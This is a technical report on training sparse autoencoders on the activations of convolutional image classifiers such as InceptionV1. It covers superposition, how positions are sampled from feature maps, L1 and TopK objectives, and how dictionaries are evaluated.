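# Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of convolutional networks

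## Feature maps, polysemantic channels and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list, called the dictionary, in the hope that each pattern has a single meaning a person can name. Most SAEs are trained on language models, but researchers have also trained them on convolutional networks that classify images. Earlier, in 2020 and 2021, researchers had examined one such network, InceptionV1, unit by unit, and could not interpret many of the units because they responded to several unrelated things.

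### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each a block of weights that covers a window of, say, 3 by 3 positions. For each filter, the layer multiplies the numbers in the window by the weights, adds up the products, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The layer repeats the calculation across the image with the same weights, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture.

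A convolutional layer outputs a *feature map*, a grid of height by width positions with one number per filter at each position. One filter's output across the whole grid is a *channel*. Most of the literature calls a channel a *neuron*, and this report uses the two words interchangeably. All the channel values at one position form an *activation vector*, which an SAE takes as input. In the InceptionV1 layer mixed3b, the feature map measures 28 by 28 by 480, so one image yields 784 activation vectors of 480 numbers each.

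*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, for that year's ImageNet challenge, in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and passes them through three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, and then nine "mixed" layers, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each mixed layer runs four *branches* in parallel on the same input. Three branches apply filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions respectively, and the fourth, a pooling branch, takes the largest value in each neighbourhood and then applies a 1×1 filter. The layer then concatenates the four outputs into one vector. To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first pass their input through a 1×1 layer with fewer channels.

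| Layer | Grid | Channels | 1×1 / 3×3 / 5×5 / pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | no branches |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | no branches |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | no branches |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 64 / 128 / 32 / 32 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 128 / 192 / 96 / 64 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 192 / 208 / 48 / 64 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 160 / 224 / 64 / 64 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 128 / 256 / 64 / 64 |
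| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 112 / 288 / 64 / 64 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 256 / 320 / 128 / 128 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 256 / 320 / 128 / 128 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 384 / 384 / 128 / 128 |

The first five layers, which researchers call early vision, have 1,056 channels between them.

A ResNet, another common type of image classifier, uses shortcuts instead of InceptionV1's branches. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines a block's output as y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is the correction the block computes. An activation vector in a ResNet is therefore a running sum of contributions from many blocks, whereas a vector in an InceptionV1 mixed layer concatenates the outputs of four branches.

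### Finding out what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find what a channel means is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it, called its *dataset examples*. Looking only at the strongest activations can mislead, because a unit can respond strongly to one thing and more weakly to something broader or quite different. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore divides the range from zero to the unit's maximum into ten equal intervals and draws images at random from each.

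The other standard tool is *feature visualisation*, which generates an image that strongly activates a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and use the network's derivatives to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the channel's activation. They change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without further constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

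People use optimised images and dataset examples together because they fail in different ways. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, whereas in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog, the lawn or something else might be responsible. But optimisation usually yields only one extreme example. For channel 143 of mixed4a, it produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggest the top of a dog's head. When *Feature Visualization* optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes, and their common feature was fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to dog fur.

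Both tools also depend on having the correct version of the network. Gorton found that a widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation layer, which changed its behaviour significantly, and had to correct the copy first.

### The Circuits project and the channels it could not read

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the programme of the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. It proposes treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study. It claims that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form *circuits* that a person can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It describes these claims as speculative and deliberately strong. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the series,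 compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, meaning any weighted combination of channels. The simplest such combination is a single channel. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) later explained why single channels were a good place to start, using the term *privileged basis*. In some representations, such as word embeddings, no axis is special, because one could scramble the axes with a random linear map and undo the map in the following weights without changing the model's output. A convolutional layer applies its ReLU to each channel separately, which breaks this symmetry and makes features more likely to line up with channels, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

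*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often look interpretable, but less often than single channels do. The Circuits researchers found channels that respond to curves at particular orientations, to boundaries with fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and to dog heads in any pose.

They also found channels like number 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation suggests that the channel responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle property they share, because the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single kind is *monosemantic*.

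Polysemantic channels were a particular problem for Olah and colleagues, who were trying to understand networks by reading their weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and the weight alone is not enough to tell them apart. They called this a major challenge for their agenda and hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features.

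### Superposition

One circuit in *Zoom In* hinted at a cause. A channel in mixed4c responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such channel, and the weights spread the car signal over several channels that mainly respond to dogs. Since the network already had a clean car channel, this mixing is odd unless it saves something. Olah and colleagues suggested that it saves channels, and that a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

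Elhage and colleagues developed the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a network represents more features than it has channels by using a different combination of channels for each feature, with some channels shared between combinations.

For example, a layer with two channels could represent a dog's snout by the direction (1, 0), a floppy ear by (0, 1) and a car by (0.6, 0.8). A snout alone activates only the first channel, an ear alone activates only the second, and a car alone activates both. The first channel therefore responds to snouts and cars, and the second to ears and cars. Both channels are polysemantic, and the layer represents three features with two numbers.

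The vector (0.6, 0.8) is ambiguous, because it could also come from a snout at strength 0.6 together with an ear at strength 0.8. We can choose between the two readings by assuming *sparsity*, which means that most features are absent most of the time. If each feature occurs at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, a car alone is about a hundred times as common as a snout and an ear together. But if snouts and ears tend to occur together, as they do on dogs, choosing the sparser reading will sometimes mean mistaking a dog for a car.

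Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a tidier arrangement of three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. When only one feature is active, a simple decoder with a ReLU recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active they cancel to zero, and no decoder of any kind can distinguish that from an empty image. (A pair of ReLU channels could not hold this arrangement, since it needs negative values.)

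Elhage and colleagues point out that a space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. With hundreds of channels, features can therefore overlap much less than they do in two dimensions, and each can interfere only slightly with any other. Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can learn to fit in more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

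These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. A polysemantic channel also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the channel axes. Every channel responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict which of four mutually exclusive features is present. Training favours a polysemantic neuron here, because the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two.

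A method that searches for better directions can undo a rotation and can sometimes undo superposition. It cannot separate the two features of the single neuron, because the neuron's activation is the same for both.

### The sparse autoencoder as a remedy

If the layer's vectors really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. An SAE approximates each activation vector x as

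$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where b is a constant vector and only a few of the numbers f_i(x) are non-zero for any given x. Each i is one *dictionary feature*. The number f_i(x) is its activation, and the vector d_i, its *decoder direction*, is what it adds to the reconstruction when active. Whatever part of x the sum fails to reproduce is the *reconstruction error*. The number of dictionary features divided by the number of channels is the *expansion factor*. At a factor of 8, a dictionary for all of mixed3b would have 3,840 features. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep both the error and the number of active features small.

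In the two-channel example, a perfect dictionary would contain the three directions above, with b at zero, and would represent (0.6, 0.8) as a car at strength 1 and nothing else. The SAE has to compute these strengths in one step, by multiplying x by a matrix, adding a constant and applying a ReLU. For the car, it could compute 2.5 times the first channel plus 2.5 times the second, minus 2.5. At strength 1, this correctly gives 1 for a car and 0 for a snout or an ear. But a snout at strength 2 gives 2.5, when the car's strength should be 0.

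An SAE's encoder has about the same power as a layer of the network under study, but slower algorithms search for the sparse code more thoroughly. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, and an ordinary layer certainly doesn't do it. Bricken and colleagues chose the crude encoder partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

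Sparse dictionaries descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used to model the brain's visual cortex in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Their code had more elements than the input had dimensions, and the elements could overlap. The idea returned in 2023 through work on language models. Bricken and colleagues reported dictionary features that were easier to interpret than neurons, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independent work by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.

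For a dictionary to be useful for understanding a network, Bricken and colleagues ask for more than good reconstruction. A person should be able to describe when each feature is active, the feature's effect on later layers should fit that description, and the features together should account for a significant share of what the layer does. They leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. The equation also assigns each feature a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) disputes this assumption for properties that vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve.

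Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 and used a notation that distinguishes neurons from dictionary features. For example, mixed3b/n/359 is neuron 359 of layer mixed3b, a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. In contrast, mixed3b/f/95 is feature 95 of a dictionary trained on that layer, and it responds to boundaries between objects. Neuron numbers come from the network, so they stay the same from one paper to the next. But each trained dictionary has its own feature numbering, and feature 95 in another dictionary for the same layer may be something else entirely.

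## Turning image positions into training samples

An SAE takes one activation vector at a time, but a convolutional network produces a grid of them for every image. Before training, a researcher has to cut the grids into separate vectors and decide which to keep.

### From an image to a table of vectors

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, sets out the procedure for a small case. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional classifier than InceptionV1, to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, and then studied its last feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels. The steps are:

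1. Run the frozen network on an image and copy the layer's output, a block of 768 × 7 × 7 numbers.
2. Reorder the block so that the 768 channel values at each position sit together, and flatten the grid into 49 rows.
3. Collect the rows from all the training images in one table.
4. Subtract the average row from every row, so that the dictionary only has to describe departures from the average.

Training then goes through the table in small batches. Gorton shuffles the vectors first, so each batch is a random sample of the whole dataset. Without shuffling, a batch could consist of hundreds of vectors from one photograph, and each update would shift the dictionary towards that photograph. The SAE gets no information about which image a row came from or where in the image it was.

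Sharma divides the images into training, validation and test sets before extracting any vectors. The order matters because neighbouring positions in one image have similar vectors. If vectors from the same image went into both the training and test sets, the reconstruction error on the test set would be misleadingly low.

### Checking the copy of the network

The procedure assumes that the network is the one the researcher means to study. Gorton had to correct an error in the *local response normalisation* of Lucent's InceptionV1, a PyTorch port of the TensorFlow original. Lucent is a library for feature visualisation.

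This operation divides each number in a feature map by a quantity that grows with the activity around it. BAIR's *Local Response Normalization (LRN)*, a documentation page for the Caffe library, describes a version that looks only at nearby channels in the same position, which is the kind InceptionV1 uses:

$$y_c = \frac{x_c}{\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j} x_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here j runs over the n channels centred on channel c, and α and β are fixed settings.

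An error in one of these settings changes the direction of the activation vector as well as its length, because each channel's divisor depends on its own neighbours and a wrong setting shrinks some channels more than others. This matters for an SAE because its dictionary is a list of directions. InceptionV1 also normalises near its input, so the change affects every mixed layer.

A dictionary trained on the faulty port could still reconstruct its inputs well, and the training statistics would not reveal the fault. But its features would describe a slightly different network from the one whose neurons the Circuits project catalogued. Running the same images through the original and the port and comparing their activations layer by layer would expose the difference, and this takes little compute. Gorton submitted a correction to Lucent. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization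 in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, also used Lucent, but does not say whether the network had the correction.

### Why one dictionary serves every position

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position (*weight sharing*), so a channel means the same thing in the top left of the grid as in the centre. Vectors from different positions are therefore directly comparable and can go in one table.

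Neighbouring positions in mixed3b correspond to points 8 pixels apart in the input image. If the picture moves 8 pixels to the right, the feature map moves one position to the right, except near the borders. A shift of 4 pixels is only half a position, so it changes the vectors themselves, and the dictionary has to cover those vectors too.

Weight sharing also means that one can apply the trained encoder at every position, including those that contributed nothing to training. For dictionary feature i at position p, a standard encoder computes

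$$f_i(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{ic}\, x_c(p) + b_i\Big)$$

where x_c(p) is the value of channel c at that position. This is a convolutional layer whose filters cover a single position, or a 1×1 convolution, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. Its output is another feature map, with dictionary features in place of channels. For all of mixed3b at an expansion factor of 8, one image gives 3,840 maps of 28 by 28 numbers. Each is a heatmap of one feature, and it shows where in the image the feature is active and how strongly.

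### Ten positions out of 784

The ImageNet training set contains about 1.28 million images. With 784 positions per image, mixed3b yields about a billion activation vectors, which would take up 1.9 terabytes at four bytes per channel value. Gorton takes 10 positions per image, about 1.3% of the grid, which leaves 12.8 million vectors, or 25 gigabytes. The mixed3b dictionary in the main part of Gorton's paper uses only the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch, which reduces the total to about 5 gigabytes.

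Gorton reports training on 5 billion vectors in total, over "approximately 500 epochs" (passes through the training set). These figures don't quite agree. Ten vectors from each of 1.28 million images make 12.8 million per epoch, so 500 epochs would use 6.4 billion vectors, and 5 billion would last only about 390 epochs. The figures would match if the training set had 10 million vectors, but that would require either fewer images or about 8 positions per image, and Gorton mentions neither. The epoch count may simply be a rough figure.

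Five billion is five times the number of mixed3b vectors in all of ImageNet, so the SAE must have trained on many vectors repeatedly. The paper describes a single dataset of shuffled activations. If Gorton drew the ten positions per image once and kept them, the SAE trained on the same 12.8 million vectors hundreds of times and never on the other 99% of the grid. Bozoukov, who studied the layers mixed4a to mixed4e, also takes ten positions per image, which is 5% of their smaller 14 by 14 grids. Bozoukov reports training each SAE on about a billion vectors, which corresponds to 78 passes.

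Each dictionary feature needs enough different vectors for training to determine its direction. Gorton's dictionary for the 5×5 branch has 768 features, so it has roughly 17,000 vectors per feature. Sharma uses all 49 positions from 8,000 training images, which gives 392,000 vectors for 8,192 features, or about 48 per feature. Sharma trains for 100 epochs, but this repeats the same vectors without adding new ones.

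### Which positions to keep

The simplest way to thin out the grid is to choose positions uniformly at random, which on average preserves the proportions of the full grid. Gorton instead chooses positions with probability proportional to their activation magnitude. Most positions in InceptionV1 have small activations, for example on backgrounds, and Gorton wanted to avoid spending much of the training compute on them. Bozoukov gives the same reason for a stricter rule, keeping only the ten vectors with the largest *norm* in each image. The norm is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

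Suppose that in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog covers 84 of the 784 positions, with vectors of norm 10, and the grass covers the other 700, with vectors of norm 1. Training minimises squared error, so if the SAE makes the same percentage error on both, a dog vector contributes 100 times as much to the loss as a grass vector.

| Sampling rule | Dog vectors among ten samples (average) | Dog's share of the squared error |
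|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.1 | 92% |
| Proportional to norm | 5.5 | 99% |
| Ten largest norms | 10 | 100% |

The grass has little influence on the dictionary even under uniform sampling, because its activation vectors are small and the squared error gives more weight to large ones. Sampling by norm increases that weight further.

A dictionary trained on strong positions can still have features for grass. Each image contributes ten vectors whatever it shows, so a photograph of only a lawn contributes ten grass vectors even under Bozoukov's rule. The dictionary is most likely to miss weak features that nearly always share the image with something stronger, such as a shadow under a car or a blurred crowd behind a player. If their positions never reach the top ten, the SAE never has to reconstruct them.

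The bias also affects later measurements. How often a feature is active, and how many features are active at once, will differ between a sample of strong positions and the full grid. A heatmap also applies the encoder to all 784 positions, most of which are weaker than the vectors it was trained on.

Dividing each vector's loss by its chance of selection could remove the bias under Gorton's rule, but it would make training noisier. Gorton doesn't describe doing this. The correction can't work for Bozoukov's rule, because positions outside the top ten have no chance of selection. Neither paper compares otherwise identical dictionaries trained under different sampling rules, so how much the choice matters in practice is unclear.

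Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compare ResNet50 networks trained from different random starting points. They take only the vector at the centre of each feature map, rather than selecting vectors by strength. This also biases the sample, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so objects will be over-represented and sky and ground under-represented.

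### Averaging the grid into one vector

Other researchers average the activations over all positions, so each image gives a single vector. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) average convolutional activations this way before searching for interpretable directions, and they mostly analyze an early layer of a ResNet50. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trains an SAE on the output of ResNet-18's final average-pooling layer and uses it to edit the classifier's weights.

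Averaging is easier to justify in Flovik's case because the network itself computes the average and passes only that to the classifier, so the averaged vector contains everything that can still affect the prediction. In an early layer, the next convolution takes the full grid as input, and the network doesn't use the average at that point.

Averaging over positions discards location, so Flovik needs a separate gradient-based method to find which part of an image activated a feature, whereas an SAE trained on single positions gives a heatmap directly. An average also can't distinguish a strong response at one position from a weak response spread over many.

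Averaging also mixes features from different positions. In the earlier example of a layer with two channels, a snout had the direction (1, 0), an ear (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8). If an image has a snout of strength 0.6 at one position and an ear of strength 0.8 at another, each position's vector is easy to interpret. But the two vectors add up to (0.6, 0.8), so the image has the same average as one that contains only a car of strength 1.

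Such collisions become common because averaging makes features less sparse. Suppose that a feature occurs at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, so that it is absent from 99% of single activation vectors. It is absent from the average of a 28 by 28 grid only if it is absent from all 784 positions, which happens in 0.04% of images. For a 7 by 7 grid, the figure is 61%. Real features cluster in certain images, so these numbers overstate the effect, but averages are still harder for a dictionary method that relies on most features being absent, especially in early layers with large grids.

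### Neighbours and borders

Treating positions as separate samples ignores how much of the image they share. A unit's *receptive field*, the region of the image that affects it, grows with each layer. The filter sizes and strides of InceptionV1 imply that a unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b depends on a square of up to 91 by 91 pixels. The square for the next position is shifted by 8 pixels, so the two squares share 91% of their area.

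This overlap doesn't bias the training objective, which is an average over vectors and doesn't depend on their order. But 784 vectors from one photograph contain much less information than 784 from different photographs, so it makes sense to take a few positions from each of many images. Bozoukov's rule loses some of this benefit, since the ten strongest positions may well lie side by side on the same object.

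To keep the grid from shrinking, a convolutional layer surrounds its input with zeros, called *padding*. Because of weight sharing, the filters are the same at the border as elsewhere, but some of their input there is padding, and the line where the picture stops can activate an edge detector. For more than half of the positions in mixed3b, the 91-pixel square extends beyond the image, though the outermost pixels of the square usually have little influence. A dictionary trained on all positions may therefore use some of its features to represent borders.

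Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, takes precautions against this. The method follows the same point through rotated and mirrored copies of an image, and rotation moves the corners of the grid out of the frame, so Gorton samples only from a circle within the mixed3b grid. Such a circle can cover at most 79% of the grid. Gorton again samples ten positions per image, without replacement and with probability proportional to the norm. This time, training lasts one epoch.

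### Dictionary features that span several positions

The table of vectors also can't represent an object larger than one position as a single unit. If a car wheel affects nine positions, it appears as nine unrelated rows. The SAE has to detect the wheel in each row separately, the sparsity penalty counts it nine times, and the code doesn't record that the nine rows belong together.

*Convolutional sparse coding* addresses this by giving each dictionary feature a spatial extent. It approximates the vector at position p as

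$$x(p) \approx b + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} f_i(p-\delta)\, d_i(\delta)$$

where δ runs over the offsets in a small window, and d_i(δ) is the vector that feature i adds at offset δ from its own location. With a window of 3 by 3 positions, a single activation at the centre of the wheel can account for all nine vectors. If the window contains only one position, the formula reduces to that of an ordinary SAE.

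The larger window takes more memory and compute, because each feature in mixed3b would have 4,320 numbers instead of 480. Features at neighbouring locations also overlap, so the best code for one position depends on the codes around it. Training therefore has to use patches or whole grids instead of shuffled single positions, which can no longer be treated as independent.

The idea is older than SAEs. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes a hierarchical model by Zeiler and colleagues in which each layer encodes the feature maps below it in this way, then reduces both the resolution and the number of maps by pooling. That model builds its own feature maps from sparse codes, whereas an SAE is trained on the maps of a network that was already trained for another purpose. *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression* (2018) interprets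 the layers of an ordinary convolutional network as sparse coding, but does so to support a method for reducing the storage and computation that activation maps require. Neither work learns a separate dictionary of multi-position features to interpret an already trained classifier.

Zhou and colleagues replace the 1×1 encoder with one that covers K by K positions, and apply it to DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. Their decoder still works on one position at a time, so a wheel across nine positions still needs nine separate activations. But the wider encoder can use context. If it receives the ambiguous vector (0.6, 0.8), for example, fur in the surrounding positions could indicate a dog's snout and ear rather than a car. The drawback is that a feature's activation then depends on neighboring vectors as well as the one it helps reconstruct, which makes it harder to say what the reconstructed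 vector represents by itself.

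## Training objectives and dictionary types

Once the activation vectors are in a table, a researcher chooses an *objective*, the quantity that training minimizes. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough, because a dictionary with one feature per channel can copy every vector perfectly by using the original polysemantic channels as its features. The objective also has to limit how many features are active at once. Gorton does this with a penalty, and Bozoukov with a fixed quota.

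### The L1 penalty

In the standard SAE, the encoder ends in a ReLU and the decoder is linear:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector w_i has one weight per channel. A negative constant a_i acts as a threshold, so a weak match leaves the feature at exactly zero. Training adjusts w_i, a_i, d_i and b to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

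The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which sums the lengths of the vectors that the features add to the reconstruction and multiplies the total by a coefficient λ.

The penalty multiplies each activation f_i by its decoder norm ‖d_i‖. If it used only f_i, training could halve every activation and double every decoder norm, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many earlier SAEs prevented this by fixing every decoder norm at 1. Gorton lets the norms vary and includes them in the penalty, following a recommendation by Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic.

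Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The L1 penalty falls smoothly as activations fall, but it also causes *shrinkage*, which means that activations come out smaller than the true strengths of the features. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength s, whose direction has length 1. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of 0. Kramár, Shah, Nanda and colleagues reduce shrinkage with the Gated SAE, which separates the choice of active features from the estimate of their strengths and applies the penalty only to the choice.

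Gorton used these settings for the five early layers:

| Layer | Channels read | λ | Expansion factor | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 768 |

The values of λ are hard to interpret without the scale of the activations. If all activations doubled, the squared error would quadruple and the penalty would double, so λ would have to double to keep the same balance. Gorton doesn't give the scale, so one can't compare these values with those in other papers, or infer from them that conv2d0 has a weaker sparsity constraint than the other layers.

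### TopK and dead features

For the layers mixed4a to mixed4e, Bozoukov drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations at each position:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)+a\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\top} z + b$$

A TopK autoencoder's loss is the squared error alone. Bozoukov sets k to 32 and the expansion factor to 16, so the dictionary for mixed4a has 8,192 features, of which 32 are active at any position. With an L1 penalty, a researcher has to try several values of λ to reach a particular number of active features. TopK sets that number directly, and because it doesn't penalize the activations, it also removes the cause of shrinkage.

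Bozoukov's main reason for the change was *dead features*, which never or almost never activate. A feature that is inactive on every vector has no effect on the loss, so ordinary training provides no gradient to revive it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of features died in their language-model SAEs without countermeasures. TopK doesn't solve this by itself, because a feature that never reaches the top k gets no gradient either. Gao and colleagues initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature starts out reading the channels in the same proportions in which it writes to them. They also added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the others. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

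Bozoukov goes further and ties the encoder to the decoder throughout training, so the same matrix W appears in both equations. The paper doesn't report how many features were dead as a result.

Tied weights make the encoder less flexible, but competition between features can make up for this. In the earlier two-channel layer, a snout had the direction (1, 0), an ear (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8). If the constants are zero, a car at strength 1 gives the three features scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With k = 1, only the car feature stays active, at the correct strength. A snout at strength 2 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1.2, so only the snout feature stays active. The ReLU encoder in the earlier example wrongly activated the car feature in this case. But k has to suit the input. With k = 2, the car's vector would also activate the ear feature at 0.8, and the reconstruction would be (0.6, 1.6) instead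 of (0.6, 0.8).

A fixed number of active features can't be right for every position, since a patch of plain sky gets 32 features, as many as a dog's face. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a library guide, describes a variant called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch and lets the number vary between samples.

TopK also changes what an inactive feature means. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ReLU feature activates independently of the others, whereas a TopK feature can have a positive score and still be set to zero because enough others score higher. A gap in a TopK heatmap may therefore mean that the pattern was present but 32 other features had higher scores there.

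Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs with the same number of active features. Anthropic also found a significant benefit in a replication published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, where Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well. Both comparisons used language models. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov compares TopK with L1 on the same layer of InceptionV1.

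### Features that combine other features

Both objectives reward sparse codes, but the sparsest code doesn't always use the features a researcher is looking for. Suppose that a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for a snout, (0, 1) for a floppy ear and (0.71, 0.71) for the two together. Each direction has length 1. If a snout and an ear occur at the same position, each at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1), and the dictionary can reproduce it in two ways:

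- Snout at 1 and ear at 1, with an L1 cost of 1 + 1 = 2.
- The composite at 1.41, since 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 in each channel, with an L1 cost of 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is 29% lower for the composite. TopK has a similar bias. With k = 1, the composite reproduces the vector exactly, whereas the snout alone leaves a squared error of 1. With a larger k, using the composite frees one of the k slots for another feature.

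A large dictionary makes such composites more likely because it has room for them in addition to their parts. Suppose a layer represents edges by eight orientations and five colours, which vary independently. A dictionary of 13 features could describe every edge with two active features, one for orientation and one for colour. But a dictionary of 40 features, one for each combination, would need only one active feature per edge and would have a lower L1 penalty. It would also hide that the network represents orientation and colour separately.

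*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the L1 penalty can lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this idea on two-dimensional synthetic data. But one of its authors accepted in the comments that the first dataset, which they had designed themselves, didn't have the true features they had claimed, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features. Nobody has a list of the true features in a trained classifier, and a direction that combines a snout and an ear might be how the network represents a dog's head. To find out, one has to look at how later layers use that direction.

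A sparsity penalty can also discourage composite features when their parts usually occur alone. A dictionary with only the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) could reproduce a lone snout, but it would need both features, for a total penalty of 1.41, compared with 1 for a snout feature. Gorton found a similar pattern in a feature that responded to curves in two very different orientations. In SAEs with higher penalties, this feature's maximum activation was lower, while the maximum activations of two features for the separate curves were higher. This is consistent with the two curves rarely occurring at the same position.

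### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that there is no gold standard for judging a dictionary, and they use the training loss as a proxy. But losses with different values of λ aren't comparable, so researchers usually report reconstruction and sparsity separately.

*Variance explained* compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average vector x̄:

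$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Strong activation vectors dominate both sums, so a dictionary can score well even if it poorly reconstructs the weak vectors that fill most of the grid.

The *average number of active features* per vector, or L0, measures sparsity. Variance explained means little without L0, because allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier. The *share of dead features* shows how much of the dictionary is unused, but it depends on how many inputs are checked. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). A feature for a rare object could look dead in a small sample of images and still be usable.

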